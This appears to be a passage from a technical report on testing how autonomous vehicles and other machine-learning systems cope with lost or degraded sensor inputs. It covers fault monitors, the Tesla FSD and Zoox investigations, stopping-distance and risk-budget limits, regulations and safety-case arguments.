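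The flags can't reveal a wrong value that arrives on time, so the monitor has two more checks. The first compares the Kistler speed with the wheel speed and with the car's combined speed estimate, and triggers a stop if either difference is too large. The second compares each measurement with the value the estimate predicts. A moderate mismatch leads to degraded mode. A critical mismatch leads to a stop if it affects the Kistler speed, or both satellite positioning and lidar. If the checks call for different modes, the car uses the most cautious one.

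This can cause a problem in the fourth case in the table. If the Kistler sensor fails at 60 metres per second and the software keeps its last reading, that reading stops matching the wheel speed as soon as the car brakes for a corner. The comparison can then trigger an emergency stop instead of the intended slowdown. To detect this problem, the tester has to keep driving for a while after the loss.

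The threshold for these comparisons is also hard to choose. In Shan and colleagues' fault-free laps, the tyres slipped by up to about 10%. If the front wheels slip by that much while braking at 50 metres per second, their sensors read 5 metres per second too low. A limit of 4 metres per second could then stop a healthy car, but a limit of 6 would miss a real error of 5.

To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the monitor raises an alarm only if more than a set share of recent readings exceed the limit. If it receives 100 readings per second and requires more than half of the last 20 to exceed the limit, a lasting fault triggers the alarm after 0.11 seconds. In that time, the car travels about 8 metres at its top speed of 71 metres per second. A fault that corrupts only every third reading never triggers the alarm.

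Some tests need a sequence of failures. If satellite positioning fails first and the lidar a minute later, the car goes from full racing speed straight to an emergency stop. A more cautious rule would slow the car after the first loss, but it would also make the lap slower whenever the satellite signal dropped out for a moment. If a loose connector makes the Kistler signal come and go, the car could switch back and forth between modes, because the mode depends only on the current flags. Requiring a few seconds of healthy data before the car returns to normal mode would prevent this.

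The emergency stop needs testing as well. At the highest braking rate in the experiments, about three times the acceleration of gravity, a stop from top speed takes 2.4 seconds and 86 metres. A real stop would take longer, because the air presses the car onto the track less as it slows. A car that holds its heading for that distance leaves the track in a bend, and on a straight it becomes an obstacle for the cars behind.

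Shan and colleagues leave the thresholds and timings to be chosen for each vehicle, and their tests focus on overtaking, recovery from a spin and driving on new circuits. The monitor is a useful example of how to design operating modes, but these experiments don't show how reliably it detects faults.

### When the fallback is a driver

Handing control to a person can fail even if the monitor works, as it did on Air France flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected without a clear message about the cause. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns both the monitor and the handover. FSD observes the road with cameras alone, and a human driver must supervise it and intervene when necessary. The most detailed public account is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that closed the agency's preliminary evaluation on 18 March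 2026.

When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor for poor visibility, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA had identified four crashes when it opened its evaluation in October 2024, and nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. NHTSA estimates that the engineering analysis that followed covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

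The monitor allegedly fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately, though NHTSA has not established this defect. A time-out would not have helped, because the cameras were apparently working but glare, fog or dust obscured their view.

Tesla's analysis found that the update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This doesn't mean the update would have prevented them, and even if it had, six crashes would remain. The count of nine may also be too low because, according to NHTSA, limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven, which is presumably one reason the agency later asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD.

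That request is part of the letter that NHTSA sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026. The agency also asked for most of a time budget. For visibility conditions in which FSD hands over control, Tesla has to state the time:

- from the obscuration first coming into view to the system recognising it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from the first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

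The driver responds after the alert, and the letter separately requests studies of driver reaction times. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. An average detection time that left out those conditions would make the system look better than it is.

NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed losses and false alarms. It wants the numbers of correct and incorrect detections for two versions of the monitor, their thresholds, and the amount of fog, glare and dust in their training data. These questions suggest that the monitor is at least partly a learned model. The agency also asks whether changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking led to more missed ones. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may take longer to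 notice a real alert.

Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But in an April 2025 earnings call, the company said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare. It has also posted that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD can operate in all conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these posts match what the system can do. In March, the agency still lacked information on when Tesla had deployed photon counting and in which cars. Even if photon counting works as described, Tesla's claim about it covers only glare, and the investigation also covers fog and dust.

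Drivers are responsible for supervising the car, and those who are watching the road can often see fog without an alert. But they can't tell from the view through the windscreen whether the fog has impaired the software. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that visibility had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

People also become less attentive when automation works well most of the time, which researchers call automation complacency. Digital Trends (2026) reports that Tesla's main check on drivers is a cabin camera that follows their face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, this check does not activate if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The fallback therefore depends on an input that can also be lost, so a test should include a driver in sunglasses who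 looks away just before fog obscures the road cameras.

A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 may be a case in which the fallback, a human driver, was unavailable. A Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no evidence so far that poor visibility played a part.

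Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says that an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall. Digital Trends' report on the Fairfield crash still describes the case as an engineering analysis and mentions no recall resulting from it.

Robotaxis have no driver who can take over at once. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into the scene of a fire, which was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with guidance from a remote employee. In its account of the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that this was the only one of its kind and that no one was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles because it might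 not detect heavy smoke, and released an update on 15 July. Given the company's earlier recall over unexpected braking, tests of the update should include harmless steam from a manhole as well as smoke from a fire.

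## How much degradation is tolerable

Suppose tests show that a vehicle's detector finds 10% fewer objects when its camera fails. Whether this is acceptable depends on which objects it misses, how fast the vehicle is moving, how often the camera fails and how long each failure lasts, so no single percentage is the right limit for every system. A team can set a percentage limit for a particular system if it has worked out how the lost accuracy affects safety.

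If a fault reduces the share of pedestrians a detector finds from 99% to 94%, a drop of only five percentage points, the detector misses six times as many people. If another fault hides only objects more than 100 metres away, a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres per hour could probably still operate safely.

The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, tested a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too high, the driver may run out of charge, but if it is too low, the charger may overfill the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. Suppose the charger stops when the estimate reaches 90%. An estimate that is 12 points too high would end the charge at 78%, which is inconvenient, while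 one that is 12 points too low would take the battery past full.

Skoglund and colleagues fixed single bits of the input numbers at 0 or 1 and measured how far the network's estimate moved. Voltage faults moved it most and temperature faults least, although fixing bits at 0 had changed the temperature data more than the other inputs. Their measures don't distinguish increases from decreases in the estimate, and the researchers set no limit for an acceptable change. The recordings covered only discharging batteries. The experiment therefore shows which inputs the network depends on, but not which faults a car could tolerate.

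### Ways of setting a limit

| Basis | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss of accuracy | At most 5% less average precision | Easy to measure and to compare between software versions | No direct link to harm |
| Parity | At least as good as a simpler model or a careful driver | Refers to a performance that people already know | The comparison may be unsafe, or may hide bad cases |
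| Physical requirement | The vehicle can stop within the distance it can see | Follows from the task | Covers only the situations someone thought of |
| Share of a risk budget | Camera failures cause at most one hazard in 100 million hours | Counts how often and how long inputs are missing | Needs rates that are hard to measure |

A fixed limit on accuracy loss works well as an alarm during development. If a new software version loses 12% of its precision without radar and the previous one lost 4%, something has gone wrong, and an automatic test can find it overnight. As a safety criterion, a fixed limit favours models that were poor to begin with, which is the same flaw that relative error has.

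Checking whether a degraded model still matches a simpler one shows whether the vehicle should switch to the simpler model after a loss. In Xie and colleagues' lidar test, the camera-only version of BEVFusion did better than the combined one, so a company that had both should switch. But the camera-only version may itself be too poor to drive on. Matching the constant guess in Brandt and colleagues' benchmark is an even lower standard.

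Parity with a human is easier to explain to the public. The rules for driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). The word "competent" matters because accident statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system could match the average driver and still do worse than a careful one.

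Human parity is hard to apply to the loss of a single sensor. If a vehicle reacts faster than people in ordinary traffic, its safety record over a whole year could match theirs even if it drove very badly for some hours without lidar. A person whose windscreen suddenly turns opaque usually notices and brakes. A fairer test would compare the vehicle with a careful driver in the same fog or snow, including how much that driver slows down.

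### The stopping-distance limit

A physical requirement starts from what the machine has to do. A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

If d is the distance at which the vehicle can detect an obstacle, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is:

v = −a · t + √(a² · t² + 2 · a · d)

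For example, suppose a vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. It can stop within a detection range of 80 metres from speeds up to 28.1 metres per second, or about 101 kilometres per hour. If the range falls to 40 metres, the maximum speed is about 69 kilometres per hour.

A fault that halves the range from 80 to 40 metres is therefore acceptable if the vehicle slows from 101 to 69 kilometres per hour. In a town, at 50 kilometres per hour, the vehicle needs only 23 metres and doesn't have to slow down. On a motorway, at 101 kilometres per hour, even a 1% loss of range breaks the requirement. Because the tolerable loss depends on speed, the limit has to be set for range and speed together rather than as a percentage of range alone.

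The vehicle also has to detect the loss before it can slow down. If it is still travelling at 101 km/h when a stationary lorry comes into view at 40 metres, it hits the lorry at about 79 km/h. Even after it detects the loss, braking to 69 km/h takes 1.5 seconds at full force.

Snow can shorten the detection range and weaken braking at the same time. If the braking rate also halves, to 3 metres per second squared, a range of 40 metres permits only 51 kilometres per hour. A team that calculates the allowance for poor visibility using dry-road braking would let the vehicle drive much too fast in snow.

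Regulators already use this method. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's input. It sets minimum forward detection ranges for each maximum speed, assuming braking of 5 metres per second squared:

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
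| 130 km/h | 150 m |

At 100 kilometres per hour, braking alone takes about 77 metres, which leaves 13 metres, or just under half a second, to react. At 60 kilometres per hour, the figures in the table leave more than a second.

These are minimum values for the system as its manufacturer declares it. When the actual range or braking is worse, the system has to lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. For bad weather, the regulation lists reducing speed, handing back control and switching off as possible responses. The rules for broken equipment are stricter. If a failure affects safe operation or the system's functions, the system generally has to ask the driver to take over at once, and slowing down is not enough.

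The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. A learned detector has no single such distance. It might find 99.9% of cars at 40 metres, 99% at 60 and 90% at 80, and a smaller share of motorcycles at every distance. Somebody has to choose the percentage that counts as reliable, so the limit depends on a probability even though it looks purely physical.

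The formula also covers only obstacles visible from far enough away, so it does not apply to a child who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, or to a vehicle approaching from the side. On a motorway, a car that slows sharply to compensate for damaged sensors may be hit from behind.

### A share of the risk budget

Probabilities also allow for the fact that some losses are rare or brief. Divide the operating time into loss patterns, so that every moment belongs to exactly one of them. The hazard rate in a pattern is the expected number of hazards per hour while it lasts. The total is:

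total hazard rate = p₁ · h₁ + p₂ · h₂ + p₃ · h₃ + …

Here p is the share of time the system spends in a pattern, and h is the hazard rate in that pattern. Driving with every sensor working is one of the patterns. A rare pattern can have a high hazard rate and still add little to the total.

Suppose a camera fails once in 10,000 hours. In 99% of failures, the monitor detects the fault and the vehicle reaches a safe state within 2 seconds. The other 1% go undetected for an hour. While the vehicle drives without its camera, hazards arise at a rate of 0.1 per hour. These numbers are illustrative.

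| Camera failures | Share of time | Hazard rate | Contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed, 2 seconds each | 5.5 in 100 million | 0.1 per hour | 5.5 in a billion |
| Unnoticed, 1 hour each | 1 in a million | 0.1 per hour | 100 in a billion |

Camera failures add about 11 hazards per 100 million hours, and about 95% of these come from unnoticed failures. Halving the response time from 2 seconds to 1 would lower the total by less than 3%. Raising the share of failures that are noticed from 99% to 99.9% would cut it to about 1.6 per 100 million hours. A routine check that limited every unnoticed failure to six minutes would reduce it just as much.

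Reversing the calculation gives the tolerable degradation. If the company allows camera failures to cause at most one hazard in 100 million hours, it divides this limit by the share of time without the camera. With 99% detection, the hazard rate while the camera is missing must stay below about 0.0095 per hour, or one hazard in 105 hours. With 99.9% detection, it may rise to 0.064 per hour, or one in 16 hours. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on the monitor used with it.

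The example assumes that a detected failure is harmless after two seconds. If the vehicle then waits ten minutes on the hard shoulder, where the hazard rate is 0.001 per hour, the wait adds about 1.7 hazards per 100 million hours. This hardly matters with 99% detection but doubles the total with 99.9%, so the calculation needs a separate term for the fallback.

One source for a risk budget is the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, which suggests 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, that is one death per 500 million kilometres. The figure covers every cause of death, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

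The figure comes from EU accident data, according to guidance on the regulation from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The JRC says these data don't reflect how competent and careful drivers perform, which the regulation also asks manufacturers to consider where data on such drivers exist. It adds that manufacturers may take into account that the public accepts crashes by automated vehicles less readily than other crashes.

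The camera example can't be compared directly with the European figure, because that figure is for deaths and not every hazard causes one. If one hazard in 100 ended in a death, camera failures would cause about 1 death per billion hours and use up 1% of the budget. The company has to decide whether 1% is a fair share. It could assign generous shares to the failures it finds hard to prevent and present the result as a derivation, so an assessor should ask for the shares before the tests begin.

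The JRC also warns against judging overall acceptability by simply adding up residual risks, meaning those that remain after all safety measures. The warning concerns weaknesses that appear in rare and unusual conditions, such as poor sensor visibility in particular weather. Adding up risks can count the same hour twice, once as "camera lost" and once as "heavy rain". It can also rely on a hazard rate from the wrong conditions. Suppose 90% of camera failures happen in rain, and the hazard rate without a camera is 0.5 per hour in rain and 0.1 in dry weather. The average rate without a camera is then 0.46 per hour, so a team that measured it only on dry roads would underestimate the risk by a factor of 4.6.

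The guidance also lets a company split the budget between parts that must all fail before harm occurs, but only if their failures are sufficiently independent.

The sum is most useful for finding out which number matters. Even if nobody knows whether the hazard rate without a camera is 0.05 or 0.2, unnoticed failures account for most of the sum at any value in that range, so the company should improve the monitor first.

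### Published limits

For driving, the published numbers concern detection range and the safety of the whole vehicle. The European regulation sets no number for how much performance a vehicle may lose when a sensor fails. It requires the system to respond safely to a fault that "does not significantly compromise" its performance, but doesn't define "significantly". If the vehicle can no longer drive, the system must bring it to a safe stop. A manufacturer that wants its vehicles to continue in a partial mode has to state which failures trigger it and what the vehicle can still do. These provisions are from the 2022 text, which the European Commission has since amended.

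The new United Nations rules take a similar approach. The forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require a safety case, and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft prescribed no single performance measure. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

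Leaving the number open makes sense because a limit that suits a slow shuttle would be wrong for a lorry on a motorway. But a manufacturer can then choose a limit it already meets, and outsiders will find it hard to compare manufacturers.

Medical regulation sets more numerical limits, though still none for missing data. A continuous glucose monitor measures sugar through a sensor worn on the body and can send its readings to an insulin pump. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), an order from the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, lists "sensor signal dropout" as a risk because patients can't make treatment decisions without readings. The manufacturer has to show that the monitor has no "clinically significant gaps" that would keep connected devices from working as intended, but the order sets no maximum length for a gap.

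A physical calculation could set a limit on how long a signal can be missing. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre when the signal disappears and is falling by 2 per minute. It will reach 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar, after 20 minutes. If the pump needs 10 minutes' warning to help, the longest tolerable gap is 10 minutes. From a starting level of 90, the tolerable gap would be zero.

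The FDA sets detailed accuracy limits for readings that do arrive. The table shows the share of readings in adults that must be close to a laboratory measurement.

| Monitor reading (mg/dL) | Close agreement | Rough agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

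The percentages apply to the lower end of a confidence range, so a manufacturer needs a higher percentage of close readings in a small study than in a large one. To show more than 85%, it needs about 92 close readings out of 100, or 870 out of 1,000, if the readings are independent.

These limits apply only to readings that exist, so a monitor can pass by suppressing inaccurate ones. Suppose 820 of a monitor's 1,000 readings below 70 are close. At 82%, it fails. If its software suppressed 100 of the inaccurate readings, 820 of the remaining 900 would be close, and at 91% it would pass. The patient might be better off without the bad readings, but only if the gaps are short, so a limit on accuracy needs to be paired with a limit on missing data. The FDA does require the label to describe how often gaps occurred in the clinical study and how long they lasted.

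### Who bears the risk

A patient who wears a glucose monitor takes the risk of a gap in its readings and also benefits from it, but a pedestrian doesn't benefit that way from a passing robotaxi and hasn't agreed to share the road with one that has lost its lidar.

Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 of them people in cars and 20 pedestrians. Automated cars replace human drivers, and the numbers change to 30 and 30. The total has fallen by 40, but 10 more pedestrians die each year. The case for judging by the total is strong, because blocking the cars would save those 10 pedestrians but lead to 50 more deaths inside cars. But a manufacturer usually has other options. If the additional pedestrians die when a sensor is missing, the cars could drive more slowly after a loss, which would make pedestrians safer and add a few minutes to passengers' trips. The European regulation forbids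 treating the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of people inside. A separate limit for each group, in addition to the total, would put this into practice.

Averages over time raise a similar problem. In the camera example, the average hazard rate is about 1.1 per 10 million hours, but anyone in the vehicle during an unnoticed failure faces a rate almost a million times higher. This difference can be fair if failures happen at random, since every passenger then starts a journey with the same tiny risk. It is harder to defend if failures repeatedly affect the same people, such as those who live where it snows or who can only afford old cars with worn connectors.

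A glucose monitor fails the FDA's requirement if it reads above 180 mg/dL even once in a study when the laboratory value is below 70, however accurate its thousands of other readings are. A pump acting on that reading could give insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is already too low. A study with no such errors still can't prove that they never happen, as the rule of three shows.

A vehicle manufacturer could likewise combine a limit for the total with a ceiling on the hazard rate in any one loss pattern. With a ceiling of 0.01 per hour, the camera example would fail even with 99.9% detection, and the company would have to improve the model as well as the monitor. But no vehicle can meet this ceiling for every conceivable failure, such as the loss of all power at full speed, so the ceiling needs an exemption for extremely improbable patterns. The United Nations regulation for lane-keeping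 systems has a category for severe failures with a "very low probability of occurrence", but its definition doesn't include a number.

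## How test results support a safety argument

A safety case for the braking vehicle has to connect a limited number of tests to a claim about years of future driving. Suppose the company claims that the risk from lost inputs stays within its share of the risk budget. The argument needs six premises:

1. The fault list includes every kind of loss that adds noticeably to the risk.
2. The injected faults affect the vehicle as real ones would.
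3. The tests cover the combinations, timings and traffic situations that matter.
4. While inputs are missing, degradation stays within the tolerable limit.
5. The vehicle detects each loss and responds in time.
6. The tested version and test conditions match those in use.

Test runs directly measure degradation and detection. The other premises concern whether those measurements apply to real losses on the road, so they also need evidence such as maintenance records and data logs. If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows.

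### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. The templates have three main elements. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence consists of facts, and an argument links the two. The claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the team divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

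Every such division needs a side claim, which explains why the smaller claims are enough. For example, a team might divide "the vehicle detects a lost camera" into claims about silent, frozen and blocked cameras. The side claim is that a camera can't be lost in any other way. A team that doesn't write down the side claim could prove all three claims and still overlook a camera whose images arrive late.

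A defeater is a reason a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test without the camera in which the vehicle hit a pedestrian dummy. An undercutting defeater only casts doubt on the support for the claim. For example, the vehicle may have stopped for the dummy only because the dummy reflected radar better than a person does. The vehicle may still be safe, but the team needs a better test to show it.

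The templates are meant as a framework to build on. Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle at the time of publication, and they note that most of the difficulty lies in the reasoning behind the side claims.

### Gaps in the fault list

Evidence for the first premise comes from failure analysis, workshop records and data logs. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, extends failure mode and effects analysis to eleven steps in developing a model. Its examples for the step that brings in data from different sources include dropped messages, sensors with mismatched timing and incompatible data formats.

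Some safety teams rank failures by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Suppose a rare but deadly sensor loss has ratings of 10, 1 and 4, in that order, and a minor fault has ratings of 3, 6 and 5. The products are 40 and 90, so a team that works down from the highest number could run out of time before it reaches the deadly loss. The team should review the most severe failures separately.

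The safety argument only needs failures missing from the fault list to add little risk, even though nobody can prove that the list is complete. Failure records can help to put an upper limit on the share of failures that are unlisted. If the last 300 camera failures all matched an entry on the list, the rule of three puts the unlisted share below 1% with 95% confidence.

Leaving even 1% of failures unlisted may be too much. In the earlier example, a camera fails once in 10,000 hours, and 0.1 hazards occur per hour while it is missing. If 1% of failures are unlisted and each goes unnoticed for an hour, they cause 10 hazards per 100 million hours, ten times the example's budget. The records also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

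A monitor that responds to symptoms, such as a disagreement between camera and radar, can catch some failures whose causes nobody listed. The premise that the list of losses is complete enough fails if an unlisted loss occurs in service and noticeably increases the risk. The team then has to find out whether it missed one failure or several related ones.

### Imitated faults and real ones

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four test settings, each of which has a different weakness.

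| Setting | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle and surroundings | Can stage crashes safely and repeat them | Sensor data may be unrealistic |
| Real computer, simulated surroundings | Includes the hardware that runs the model | Sensor data may still be unrealistic |
| Test track | Real sensor data with little risk to others | Hard to repeat exactly |
| Public road | Real data and unexpected events | No control over conditions, and more risk to others |

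A team can do the many runs it needs in simulation and use the test track to check whether the simulated faults are realistic. In Tian and colleagues' tests, about four in ten simulated violations with a partly covered camera did not recur in the real car, so the track check can change the result.

A team can answer doubts about realism by showing that the injected fault is harsher than a real one, but only if it is harsher for the whole system. A black image contains less information than a frozen one, but a simple monitor can recognise it at once. The frozen image is more dangerous because it may get past the monitor and keep showing an empty road when the road is no longer empty.

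A more direct check is to record the data from a real failure and replay it through the model and monitor. If the vehicle brakes with the imitation but not with the recording, the second premise is false for that fault. The imitation has to lead to the same alarms and decisions as the recording, but it doesn't have to match every pixel.

### Untested situations

The braking vehicle has only three sensors, so its company can test all seven combinations of lost sensors. Choosing the situations in which to test them is harder.

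ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is an international specification for AI in vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to an example camera system that detects stop signs. People who did not work on the model prepare the images for its final test. They include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. A team could test lost inputs in a similar way, for example with a camera failure at the highest permitted speed just before a pedestrian steps into the road.

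The model might still fail in a situation that nobody tested. The team can estimate how often such a situation occurs and assume that every occurrence leads to a hazard. Suppose one in 1,000 camera failures happens in an untested type of situation. With one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that makes 10 hazards per 100 million hours, which again exceeds the example budget tenfold. The team would then have to test this situation or keep the vehicle out of it.

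Logs can refute the coverage premise without any new tests. For example, if they show that the camera and radar often fail together in heavy rain, then testing their joint failure only in dry weather is not enough.

### A limit that tracks the hazard

Hawkins requires the stop-sign detector to detect signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or 58 frames at ten frames per second. If the misses are spread evenly, the detector misses about three frames per sign, which should do no harm.

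But a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame also reaches 95%, and a six-second camera dropout can cause this. The average therefore can't show whether the fourth premise holds. Hawkins also describes a better way to set a limit, in which engineers work out how many times the vehicle must detect each sign to respond safely. A dropout test could count the signs detected fewer times than this and report the longest run of missed frames.

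The loss of redundant sensors raises a similar problem. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them detects 99.1%. If two of the sensors fail, a majority of the remaining three detects 97.2%. Detection drops by only two percentage points, but the system misses more than three times as many objects. The majority vote helps less in both cases if the sensors tend to miss the same objects.

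If a test shows a hazard rate above the limit, the company has to change the vehicle or narrow the safety claim, for example to speeds below 30 kilometres per hour. Tests that produce no hazard support only an upper bound on the hazard rate, and that bound depends on the number of independent runs.

### Monitors that fail with the model

For the fifth premise, the company needs tests in which the real monitor has to find each loss and the vehicle has to respond. The Adelard templates surround a learned model with guards, which are monitors of three types:

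- An environment guard checks whether conditions such as light and weather are suitable for the model.
- A health guard looks for signs that the model itself is under stress, such as a prediction that changes when the input changes slightly.
- A behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within known bounds.

A health guard could easily miss a frozen camera. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one method that makes small changes to the most influential parts of the input and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If the frozen image is sharp and shows an empty road, the prediction may stay the same every time. The vehicle therefore also needs a check on its inputs, such as a frame counter.

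A monitor can fail together with the model if both depend on the same images. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's system fails to detect poor visibility. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving guards different kinds of input data and, where possible, a separate computer. They also suggest keeping learned models out of the guards, because guards need stronger evidence than the model they protect. If every sensor fails, the vehicle can slow to a stop using what they call an "eyes closed" strategy.

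The claim that the vehicle handles every loss in time depends on a safe response as well as detection. One dangerous loss that goes undetected, or one response that takes longer than the fault-tolerant time interval, contradicts it. A claim about 99.9% of losses could still hold after a rare miss, but the risk budget would have to include such misses.

### Differences between test and use

The company can support the sixth premise by recording the software version, sensor models and settings used in each test, as well as the roads, speeds and weather. It then has to compare these records with the vehicles it sells.

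In Hawkins' example, the vehicle will drive in the UK, but the images come from German roads and a different camera. The team removes road signs that don't occur in the UK and argues that the cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. This may be enough for detecting signs in complete images. To cover camera dropout, the team would also have to compare the cameras' driver software, since two cameras with the same resolution can behave differently after a lost connection.

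No test vehicle exactly matches every vehicle in a fleet, because connectors wear, lenses get scratched and owners drive to new places. Developers can account for this by stating in advance how far vehicles may differ from the test vehicle and testing near those limits. If fleet data show vehicles outside the limits, the safety claim does not cover them.

### An outline for the braking vehicle

The outline below applies the six premises to camera failures, using the figures from the risk-budget example. The tests and records are invented.

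- Top claim: in city traffic at up to 50 kilometres per hour, camera failures cause at most one hazard in 100 million hours.
- Side claim: the share of time without the camera, multiplied by the hazard rate during that time, gives the risk from camera failures.
  - Fault list: it covers the camera failures that matter. The evidence is a failure analysis, workshop records and data logs. A connector fault that leaves no log entry is an open defeater.
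  - Realism: the imitated failures lead to the same decisions as real ones. The evidence is a set of recordings from unplugged, frozen and dirty cameras, replayed through the vehicle's software.
  - Coverage: the tests include the dangerous situations and all failures that share a cause. The evidence is a test plan that covers each camera failure with the relevant manoeuvres and weather.
  - Degradation: without the camera, there are at most 0.064 hazards per hour. The evidence is 47 hours of representative driving without a hazard.
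  - Detection: the vehicle notices at least 99.9% of failures and reaches a safe state within two seconds. A check limits every other failure to one hour. The evidence is 3,000 independent injected failures with no miss or late response, plus tests of the hourly check.
  - Match: vehicles in use have the tested software and cameras and stay within the tested conditions. The evidence is a version register and a limit on where and how fast the vehicle may drive.

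The 47 hours come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 47 is about 0.064. But 47 hours on an empty test track would provide very little evidence, because the limit applies to city traffic and to the conditions in which cameras fail.

Confidence also falls when the company combines its figures. The calculation depends on the camera's failure rate, the share of failures detected and the hazard rate without the camera. If the company has 95% confidence in the limit on each figure, its confidence that all three limits hold could be as low as 85%. A safety case that claims 95% confidence in the final result would therefore overstate the evidence.

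### Assessing a battery charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues used their battery charge estimator to study how an independent assessor could examine a learned model in an electric car. They consider underestimating the charge the most serious error.

The researchers used an LSTM that another group had trained. It produces one estimate from each block of 300 time steps, and its three inputs (voltage, current and temperature) are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. The first bit gives the sign, the next eleven give a power of two, and the remaining 52 give the digits. For each fault, the researchers held one bit of one input constant for an entire discharge of the battery.

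The researchers fixed bits 3 to 64 in each input, first at 0 and then at 1, for a total of 372 faults. They left out the first two bits because fixing them could have produced numbers large enough to cause program errors. Omitting them made the model easier to study, but a program error could also happen in a car, so an assessor would want a separate test for it.

The way computers store numbers explains much of the result. The table shows what some of the faults do to two possible readings.

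| Fault | A reading of 0.8 becomes | A reading of 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 3 fixed at 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Bit 10 fixed at 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Bit 11 fixed at 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Bit 12 fixed at 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Fixing bit 3 at 0 imitates a total loss in which the software replaces the reading with zero after scaling. Fixing bit 11 at 1 has no effect on readings between 0.5 and 1, because that bit is already 1. When the voltage reading had this fault, the estimate changed most once the charge had fallen below about 44%. For current and temperature, bit 12 had the largest effect, at charges above 72.6% for current and below 32.9% for temperature. A short test at the wrong point in the discharge could therefore make a serious fault look harmless.

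Temperature readings stay close to 1, so fixing a leading bit at 0 changes them greatly. Yet temperature faults changed the estimate least, so an assessor can't predict the harm from the size of the change in the input.

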